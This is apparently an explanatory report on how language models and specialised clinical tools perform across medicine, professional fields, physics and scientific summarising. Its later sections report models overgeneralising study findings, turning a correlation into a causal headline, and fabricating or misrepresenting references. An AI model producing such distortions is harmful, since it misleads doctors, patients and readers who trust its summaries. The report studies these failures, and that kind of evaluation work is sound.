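OpenEvidence's 25-point lead on accuracy reflects which answers physicians judged more accurate, not how often each tool was right. Across all comparisons with GPT-5.5, with and without citations, physicians thought OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time. In the remaining 40%, they saw no difference. Counting only "much better" verdicts as wins reduces OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy from 24.7 points to 9.6.

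GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. When GPT-5.5 gave the longer answer, its win difference for accuracy was about +2. But OpenEvidence led by 17 points on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length can't be the main reason it won.

OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, which is strange because the physicians rating them could not see the citations. They had some basis for judging, since an answer can name a guideline in its text. But some of them may have judged the sources by how authoritative the answer sounded, or given high marks for everything to an answer they liked.

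OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among physicians with an account and by a still clear 23 points among the rest. The difference suggests that familiarity also helped, because users recognised or preferred the style they knew. As in the NYU study, physicians often disagreed about the same pair of answers. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and only 0.09 for ease of checking.

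A bigger worry is that the test uses the kind of question OpenEvidence is built to answer. The company receives more than a million questions a day from physicians and can adjust its product to them. Feng and colleagues say this is why the result shouldn't be very surprising. They gave the general-purpose models web search but few special instructions, and they acknowledge that better prompts might have raised those models' scores.

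The physicians also compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, on which the NYU group's model graders had put a GPT model first. OpenEvidence won there too, by 14 points on accuracy and by 19 to 28 on the other criteria, so its success can't be due only to being tested on questions typical of its users.

### NOHARM

Both of these studies mainly measured which answers doctors preferred. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead ask what could happen to a patient if someone followed the advice. The expanded 2026 version of their study has 1,100 tasks, based on electronic consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians chose 100 of these cases from ten specialties and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They then approved ten variants of each case, with details altered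 in ways that shouldn't change the advice.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction, which the researchers give as an example of a weaker answer.

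To score such advice, the researchers needed a list of actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions, and physicians reduced them to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 mean that a doctor should take the action, and scores of 1 to 3 mean that a doctor should not. Omitting an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed on that rating.

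The headline measure is a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines two quantities:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all rated actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a system recommends something inappropriate, and recall falls when it leaves out something important. Actions with potential for mild, moderate and severe harm have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and actions whose value the experts thought uncertain have a weight of one third. A partly correct recommendation gets half credit.

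Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one mild, one moderate and one severe, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. A system recommends the mild and moderate ones but misses the severe one, and adds one mildly inappropriate action. Its precision is 9/10, its recall is 9/33, and its F1 is 0.42. If it recommends only the severe action and the same inappropriate one, its precision is 24/25, its recall is 24/33, and its F1 is 0.83. The second answer misses more actions but scores about twice as high. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of systems stayed stable when they varied them slightly, so the weights don't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

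Across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system's advice was safer than inaction, though not by a wide margin. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so in the other 63% of cases the experts had not unanimously agreed that any single action was vital.

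The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no significant differences between them. As a group, they also had higher F1 scores than the four best general-purpose models, whichever prompt the researchers used. Asking for a complete answer helped the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools already had careful instructions. Changing irrelevant details in a case lowered every system's score, but the clinical tools' scores fell less. This is good evidence that their advantage isn't limited to one way of asking.

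However, the margin may be small. A reviewer of the NYU paper noted that in an earlier version of NOHARM, the best specialised system had only narrowly beaten the best general-purpose model. Wu and colleagues also found that general-purpose models could improve by checking one another's work. A team of models from different companies did better than one model reviewing its own work, provided that a strong model made the final decision. General-purpose models might therefore gain some of the benefits of a specialised product without medical adaptation.

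A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78). But it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a reply to a short question. The test also ignores cost, and a benchmark that mainly penalises omissions can reward excessive recommendations. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general-purpose models, told Spichak that following its every recommendation for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

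### What happened when physicians used the tools

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including specialised tools. The order varied between physicians. Access to AI improved their F1 scores in both conditions. Physicians who used AI scored even higher, but that comparison isn't randomised, so those who chose to use it may have differed from the others.

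The assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case when they used the chat, and they left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Adding every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to the physicians' own ideas would have produced higher scores than either their plans or the model's, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model missed. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, since busy doctors tend not to write down every item that would earn points on a rubric.

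This resembles the Oxford study, in which members of the public did not benefit from chatbots' knowledge, although the physicians here benefited somewhat. Physicians' judgement about which suggestions to accept also matters. Kucharski describes an analysis of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, covering almost 1,500 patient visits. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and when they did act on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. A tool that gives slightly better answers may not improve care if its users can't pick out the bad ones.

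The trial can't show whether specialised tools help physicians more than general-purpose ones do, because it randomly assigned access to AI but let physicians with a free choice pick their own tools. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study, apparently this one, had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined, which shows that the product is popular. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the resources physicians chose were associated with better plans, and physicians who pick good tools may simply be more careful.

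### Why the studies disagree

| | NYU group | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of questions | 100 queries to a hospital's GPT system, plus MedQA and HealthBench | 620 queries to OpenEvidence, plus HealthBench | 100 cases from Stanford consultations, with 1,000 variants |
| Graders | 12 physicians for the real queries, software and models for the rest | 149 physicians matched by specialty | A language model, using ratings by 29 physicians |
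| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking, completeness | Potential harm from bad or missing advice |
| Interests | OpenEvidence alleges that the group wanted to build a rival; the group says it disclosed relevant interests | No author works for OpenEvidence, but it supplied the queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians | Several authors consult for technology companies, including Google |
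| Ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools with retrieval |

The NYU group took its real queries from users of a GPT system, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from users of OpenEvidence. In each case, the type of system the doctors had chosen won. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, each group tested its systems on work for which doctors already thought the winning type was better.

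The home advantage can't fully explain these results, because OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions when physicians judged the answers. Its lead on accuracy there was 14 points, compared with 25 on its own users' queries, but the margins of error overlap, so the size of the home advantage is uncertain.

The criteria also favoured different systems. The NYU physicians scored clarity, which was OpenEvidence's worst result, while Feng's physicians scored the quality of sources, which was its best. Clarity alone doesn't explain the NYU result, though. If the overall score is a simple average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is below every general-purpose model's overall score.

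Feng and colleagues also point to differences between the graders. Their study used many more physicians, spread over 36 states, while they describe the NYU raters as coming from a single institution and not known to be matched to the topics. Matching matters because a cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice an outdated heart drug. But physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may think better of such tools than the 98.8% who never finished the survey.

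How researchers accessed the tools may matter more than either group assumed. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API, while the NYU group used its website. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both ways, every one scored lower by hand than through its API. The tests took place on different dates, which could explain some of the gap, but the NYU group may have underestimated the tools. Equally, doctors, who use the website, may get worse answers than the API results suggest.

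The two physician comparisons may also disagree because OpenEvidence improved between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only general-purpose model in both, beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study, which used answers from February, but lost to it in the other study, which used a version of OpenEvidence from June.

The evidence leans towards the specialised tools for medical advice. NOHARM is the strongest evidence because its questions didn't come from users of any AI product, and Feng's HealthBench result also favours the specialised tools. But no one has shown that the advantage came from medical specialisation itself rather than from better instructions, a curated library or a format that doctors like. The choice of general-purpose model also matters a lot. In Feng's table, Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 19 points on accuracy, nearly as much as OpenEvidence leads Gemini.

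### A study that could settle it

A better comparison would take equal numbers of questions from users of general-purpose models, users of specialised tools, and doctors writing to human colleagues. A group with no stake in the outcome would recruit the graders and assign them questions in their own specialties. The graders would compare answers in pairs and also check each answer against a list of dangerous errors and omissions agreed beforehand, to show whether the answers doctors prefer are also safer. With at least 750 questions, the study could detect differences in harm that the NYU group had little chance of finding.

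The researchers would need to collect every system's answers in the same week, through both its API and its normal website. They should also test one general-purpose model three ways: alone, with a specialised tool's library of documents, and with that library plus the tool's instructions. This would show how much the library and the instructions each add. The companies would have to cooperate, which seems unlikely because the library and instructions are what they sell.

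Even this would only show which system gives better answers. To find out which is better for patients, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to a specialised tool, a general-purpose model or neither, and count missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and return visits. Selanikio told Spichak that evaluation needs to continue over time, and the products change quickly. Bruce reports that OpenEvidence unveiled three new models for clinicians in September 2026, less than three months after Feng's physicians finished rating the old one.

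## How much performance differs between fields, and why

In October 2026, researchers reported that a language model had solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. That April, the best models had earned no more than half of the available points for open-ended work in engineering and the applied sciences. The subject alone probably doesn't explain this gap, since physics and engineering share much of their mathematics. The two tests also used different models, tasks and scoring, so they can't show how much performance differs between fields. Tests that score several fields by one method are better for that.

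### Five professional fields

*XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks that practitioners based on their own work. In one, the model acts as a senior analyst at a credit rating agency and must compare the finances of two defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, over two years.

A language model drafted a rubric for each task, and experts refined it. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 10. An answer's score is the share of the available points it earns, so the paper's name for these scores, "success rates", is misleading. HealthBench scores answers the same way, except that some of its criteria subtract points.

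A model grader marked 14 general-purpose models on 245 of the tasks. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied sciences | Humanities and social sciences | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 49.6 | 83.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 80.6 | 64.8 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 73.8 | 65.1 | 55.4 | 44.9 | 80.1 | 64.5 |
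| GPT-5 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 69.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 38.2 |

(The overall scores also include healthcare and computer science, which had too few tasks for separate results.)

The field matters much more here than the choice between leading models. The top three are within two points of one another overall, but each scores 33 to 42 points higher in its best field than in its worst. The order of the fields is also fairly stable across models. Engineering was the worst field for all 14, and the humanities and social sciences were the best for 11.

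No model leads in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in law, engineering and the humanities, and GPT-5.4 came first in finance and education. Liu and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model to suit the field. That is good advice for finance, where GPT-5.4 leads by 11 points, but in law the top three models are within one point of each other. The samples are also small. If the 245 tasks have the same mix of fields as the full set, only about 21 are from the humanities and social sciences.

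ByteDance, which built the test, also makes Doubao, one of the top three models. All 14 models are general-purpose, so the law scores don't show whether a specialised legal research product would do better.

### Medical specialties

Performance also varies within medicine. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from English and Chinese online medical communities, each with a medical question and a verified physician's reply. Software turned each physician's advice into a rubric, which a model grader used to mark answers from 38 models. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%, but a model loses points whenever it leaves out something in the physician's reply, even if its own advice is sound.

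The models tended to do best in gastroenterology and emergency medicine. They did worst in narrower fields, such as dentistry and oral surgery, paediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. The results for narrow fields are less certain because they rest on fewer cases. The three largest specialties have 790 cases between them, including 375 in gastroenterology, while the other 35 average 56 each.

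Models that do well in one medical specialty often do well in others. Scores in cardiology had correlations above 0.9 with scores in infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine. Scores in pathology and radiation oncology were less closely related to the rest. A hospital that has tested a model on heart patients therefore knows more about how it would handle pneumonia than about how it would handle a biopsy report.

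### Forty-four occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers a wider range of work. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and estate agents, wrote tasks from their own experience. The average task would take an expert about seven hours. Other people in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

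Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the main comparison, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Results also varied by occupation, with several models close to the professional level in some and all models well behind in others. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a news report on the benchmark, notes that models could already handle discrete, well-defined projects.

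However, the results for a single occupation are shaky because experts graded only five tasks in each. They made nine comparisons per task for each model, but one unusual task still accounts for a fifth of the result. The breakdown by occupation also covers models from 2025, and newer ones have done much better overall.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

The physics result comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics for unpublished problems with definite, hard-to-guess answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less.

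One problem concerns a simplified model of a black hole, and asks roughly when information starts to come out of it. To solve it, a physicist would find an earlier paper on the same question in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, write a program to solve them, and take care at the end points, where the equations misbehave. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day for this. The models got no hints, but could write and run programs. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each model solved:

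| Model | With web search | Without web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's score reflects corrections the specialists made to errors in some of their own solutions. Its answers cost less than $3 each on average. With web search, it missed only one problem, which required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. So on this kind of task, Astra is about equally good at fluids, particle physics and cosmology, whereas Chandra and colleagues doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

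Weaker models made mistakes that would have been obvious to a specialist. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

Each model attempted the problems only once in each condition, so a difference of three or four problems doesn't mean much. Some of the specialists had used AI to work out their solutions, which could have leaked those solutions. The problems all extend known results with known techniques. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, is based on the view that an argument can be invalid even if it produces the correct number.

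### Why the scores can't go in one ranking

The best scores in physics (98%), finance (85%) and medicine (39%) are not directly comparable, because the physics figure is the share of problems solved, while the other two are shares of rubric points. The researchers also chose their tasks differently. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve, because they wanted a realistic sample of physicists' work, while Liu and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models. Even within XpertBench, engineers may have written harder tasks than historians did, which would make scores in those fields hard to compare.

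Two benchmarks in the same field can disagree just as badly. HealthBench and LiveMedBench both consist of free-form medical questions with a separate weighted rubric for each case, and both use GPT-4.1 as the grader. Yan and colleagues compared four models' scores on them:

| Model | HealthBench | LiveMedBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 17.0% |
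| GPT-4o | 32% | 5.1% |

Gemini scores more than three times as high on HealthBench as on LiveMedBench, although both test medicine. If HealthBench had tested law instead, someone would probably have concluded that Gemini was much better at law than at medicine. The models' ranking also changes, with Gemini leading Claude by 17 points on HealthBench and trailing it by one on LiveMedBench.

Physics scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. *PRL-Bench* (2026) gives credit for intermediate results as well as final answers, turns off web search and averages five attempts. Chandra and colleagues report higher pass rates than some other physics benchmarks, although they think their own problems are harder. They point to recent work suggesting that some of those benchmarks mark answers inaccurately.

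Comparing fields within one benchmark is more reliable than comparing them across benchmarks, and it lets researchers test some common explanations for why models do better in some fields than in others.

### The amount of text

The simplest explanation is that models do best in fields with the most writing to learn from. Yan and colleagues think this is why the models did well in gastroenterology and emergency medicine, which deal with common conditions. The physics results also fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 solved as many problems without web search as with it, even though many depend on detailed formulas that the researchers mostly didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

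But a shortage of text doesn't explain most of the failures in medicine. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify what went wrong in the 100 worst answers from each of six models. Missing, wrong or outdated knowledge accounted for 0 to 17% of the failures, depending on the model. Ignoring or failing to use details about the patient accounted for 35 to 48%, and applying a guideline too rigidly accounted for 22 to 32%.

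The researchers also gave models relevant medical documents for cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B, a small model, improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Lack of knowledge seems to hold back weak models much more than strong ones. Neither analysis separated the results by specialty, though, so it could still matter for strong models in dentistry or paediatric surgery.

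The explanation also fits the XpertBench results poorly. Education was one of the two weakest fields for all of the top models, even though lesson plans, textbooks and writing about teaching are plentiful. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to know how much text from each field a model had trained on, which AI companies rarely disclose.

### Whether a program can check the answer

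Kapoor and his co-authors see a gap between how models perform on verifiable and open-ended work. One plausible reason is that models are trained against automatic checks, which would also explain why they are so good at physics calculations. This training may also help explain GPT-5.4's high score in finance, since financial analysis involves a lot of arithmetic.

XpertBench's ranking of fields is hard to reconcile with this. Of the five fields with separate results, engineering has the most calculations and tests, yet every model scored lowest in it. Models usually scored highest in the humanities and social sciences, even though no program can check an interpretation of a novel or a political movement.

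The explanation may still hold if it is applied to tasks instead of fields. XpertBench's engineering tasks are open-ended, so training on problems with one right answer may not help much with them. That would explain how models can be excellent at physics calculations but mediocre at longer technical work. It doesn't explain why they do better at open-ended work in the humanities than in engineering, since a program can check neither. Perhaps a fluent, well-informed essay meets most of the criteria in a humanities rubric, while one wrong assumption ruins an engineering design. Liu and colleagues report that an early conceptual mistake often made the rest of a model's answer unusable.

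TheoPhysEval includes only verifiable problems, so it can't show whether checking explains the difference in performance. Testing this would require both verifiable and open-ended tasks from the same area of physics, of about the same difficulty for people.

### Unwritten knowledge

Supporters of specialised systems argue that broad training misses the judgement that experts rarely write down. Patwardhan and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is better evidence than a comparison between fields, because the work stayed the same. However, people might also do worse with less information, and a new employee could ask a colleague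 for the missing details.

Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in physics, where they say agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. The physicists stress that this is their experience, which they can't quantify.

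Unwritten knowledge might also explain the low scores in oral and paediatric surgery, where doctors learn a good deal by operating. It is a less natural explanation for allergy and immunology, and it fits the humanities badly. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 83% of the points in the humanities, even though historians and critics rely heavily on judgement that is hard to put into rules.

Benchmark builders tend to remove work that depends on unwritten knowledge. GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people, and XpertBench's builders dropped tasks whose success criteria experts couldn't define clearly. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval's tasks start after that decision. If unwritten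 knowledge holds models back, these benchmarks will overstate performance most in the fields that depend on it most.

### Long tasks and visual tasks

On GDPval, models did best on tasks that would take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The trouble most models had in Zhu and colleagues' simulated hospital fits this pattern. XpertBench gives a little more support, since the top models' weakest fields, education and engineering, have the longest prompts. Education prompts are about 2.6 times as long as those in the humanities and social sciences, and engineering prompts are nearly twice as long. With only five fields, this could easily be a coincidence.

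Longer tasks aren't always harder for models. Astra solved almost every physics problem, even though many would take an expert most of a day. Hours of human work may be the wrong measure of difficulty. A physicist spends much of that day on algebra and programming, which a model does quickly, and can test the program along the way. A seven-hour task for a lawyer or a nurse manager may contain many more decisions that nobody checks until the end. Task length also can't explain the gap between medical specialties, because every case in LiveMedBench needs just one reply.

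Yan and colleagues discarded cases that required images, so images can't directly explain that gap either. But Gu and colleagues showed that models have trouble with medical images, so a test with X-rays and photographs might produce larger differences between specialties.

On GDPval, models did worst on tasks that called for plain text. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% of the time on plain text. Because the plain-text tasks came from a different mix of occupations, these results don't show that plain text is harder for models, but they are evidence against the idea that visual work is always their weak point.

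Some visual mistakes were also easy to prevent. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. These disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model formatting advice and told it to convert each finished file to an image and check the layout. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of its visual mistakes but hadn't been checking for them. The new instructions, together with some changes to the software around the model, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

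### Where newer models have caught up

The gap between models and professionals on GDPval has closed quickly. A 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, reports that the best model matched or beat the professionals in roughly 74% of comparisons, up from 47.6%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 83%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article notes that GPT-5.4 ranks highest on benchmarks that OpenAI developed itself. It is also unclear from the overall figures whether the weakest occupations have caught up or the strongest have pulled further ahead.

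Models have become much better at using a computer from screenshots, which is one kind of visual work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a 75.0% success rate for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of this skill, compared with about 47% for GPT-5.2.

On XpertBench, scores rose most in finance. Google's score rose from 30.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, ByteDance's from 40.8% with Doubao 1.6 to 73.8% with Doubao 2.0 Pro, and OpenAI's from 64.5% with GPT-5 to 84.7% with GPT-5.4. Education scores rose less, by 2 to 10 points.

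The newer models are better overall but also more uneven. The difference between a model's best and worst fields grew from 27 to 32 points for Google, from 21 to 35 for ByteDance and from 20 to 42 for OpenAI. GPT-5.4 scored five points lower than GPT-5 in engineering, but that comparison may not be quite fair, because the grader's marked examples were GPT-5's own answers, which could have affected how it scored GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, so engineering may no longer be so far behind.

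## Accuracy in scientific writing

Most of the tests described so far give credit for what an answer contains. But a summary of a scientific paper can contain every important fact and still mislead by claiming slightly more than the researchers found. An answer can also be well written but poorly supported. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 scored above the average for senior trainees on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, and its explanations of correct answers were mostly good. But a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers.

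### Claims that are broader than the research

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and several versions of Llama and Claude. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of scientific abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles.

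The researchers looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

1. A generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "75%". "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
2. A result in the present tense. The past tense ties a result to the people or things in the study.
3. A recommendation, such as that doctors should use a treatment, rather than a description of what it did.

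A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it contained a broad conclusion that the original did not. Two specialists coded the texts, and a third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. Someone with a heart condition could take that claim as reassurance, even if nobody with that condition took part in the study.

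A reader would probably miss the change, because the subject and the direction of the result stay the same and only the verb tense changes, from past to present. There is no wrong number to look up, and the broader claim may be true. To see that the claim goes beyond the evidence, the reader would have to compare the summary with the original, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

Some summaries left out much more. In one trial, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

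The table shows how often the newer models overgeneralised when summarising 100 medical abstracts, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
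| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Twenty of the abstracts already had broad conclusions, and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of nearly nine in ten of the others. Telling ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek to be accurate made them broaden conclusions much more often. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that this comes from training on human ratings, since raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a cautious one.

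The study didn't test whether these errors are more common in less-covered specialisms, but its counts suggest that they depend more on how cautious the original abstract is. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had 3 more broad conclusions than the originals in general science and 30 more in medicine. Models have plenty of medical text to learn from, but the abstracts in leading medical journals are more cautious, so there are more cautious conclusions for a model to broaden.

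### Are people any better?

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a little too strong, because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did.

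The human writers were experts writing for other experts. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate, so the gap between human writers and models might be smaller there. The study measured whether a summary matched its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so some of the changes it counted were probably harmless.

Readers do seem to take broad wording at face value, though. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 432 people to rate scientific conclusions worded in different ways. Laypeople thought generic claims applied to more people than psychologists and biomedical researchers thought they did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. When asked for the best way to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose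 the generic in 52% of its runs, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. These were survey answers rather than summaries, but they suggest that the problem didn't end with GPT-4o.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on set questions about specialist papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers each, while two smaller models misread some of the field's methods. Because the field is narrow, this result counts against the idea that obscure subjects always cause errors. But answering a specific question about a study's methods is easier than deciding what a summary can leave out. Models of both sizes omitted information that the experts had included, and omitting a limit on a finding is one way to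 overgeneralise.

### The test by *Science*'s press team

The press team of the journal *Science* tested ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, for a year from December 2023 and published the results in September 2025. The team writes news briefs of 250 to 350 words that tell journalists about forthcoming papers, according to Abigail Eisenstadt, a writer on the team who led the test and described it on the podcast Grammar Girl.

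Each week, the SciPak press team gave ChatGPT papers that the team had already covered. The team used three prompts, which asked for a general summary, a more technical summary that journalists could still follow, and a summary based on the team's own template. The writer of the human brief then rated ChatGPT's versions from 1 to 5 on whether they could go into the press package and how compelling they were, and explained any dislikes. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers* quotes the verdict that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

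In Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt describes a paper that found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", which turns the correlation into a cause. When asked to cover two studies together, ChatGPT could focus on only one. It did better with review articles, where, as Eisenstadt points out, a person has already interpreted the research.

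The raters knew which version came from ChatGPT, had written the competing version themselves and had an obvious interest in the result. Eisenstadt defends the choice by arguing that someone who hasn't read the paper won't notice that a summary omits the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. That's a good reason to use raters who have read the paper, but they don't need to know who wrote each version. The schizophrenia headline is wrong regardless of who judges it, but the ratings are weaker evidence, and they concern a model that is now about three years old.

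### References that don't exist

Fabricated references are easier to count, and their frequency does seem to depend on how much has been published on a topic. In Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested how the rate varies within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, a general overview and a review of digital treatments. Depression is widely studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) least of all.

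| Disorder | Fabricated references | Real references with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
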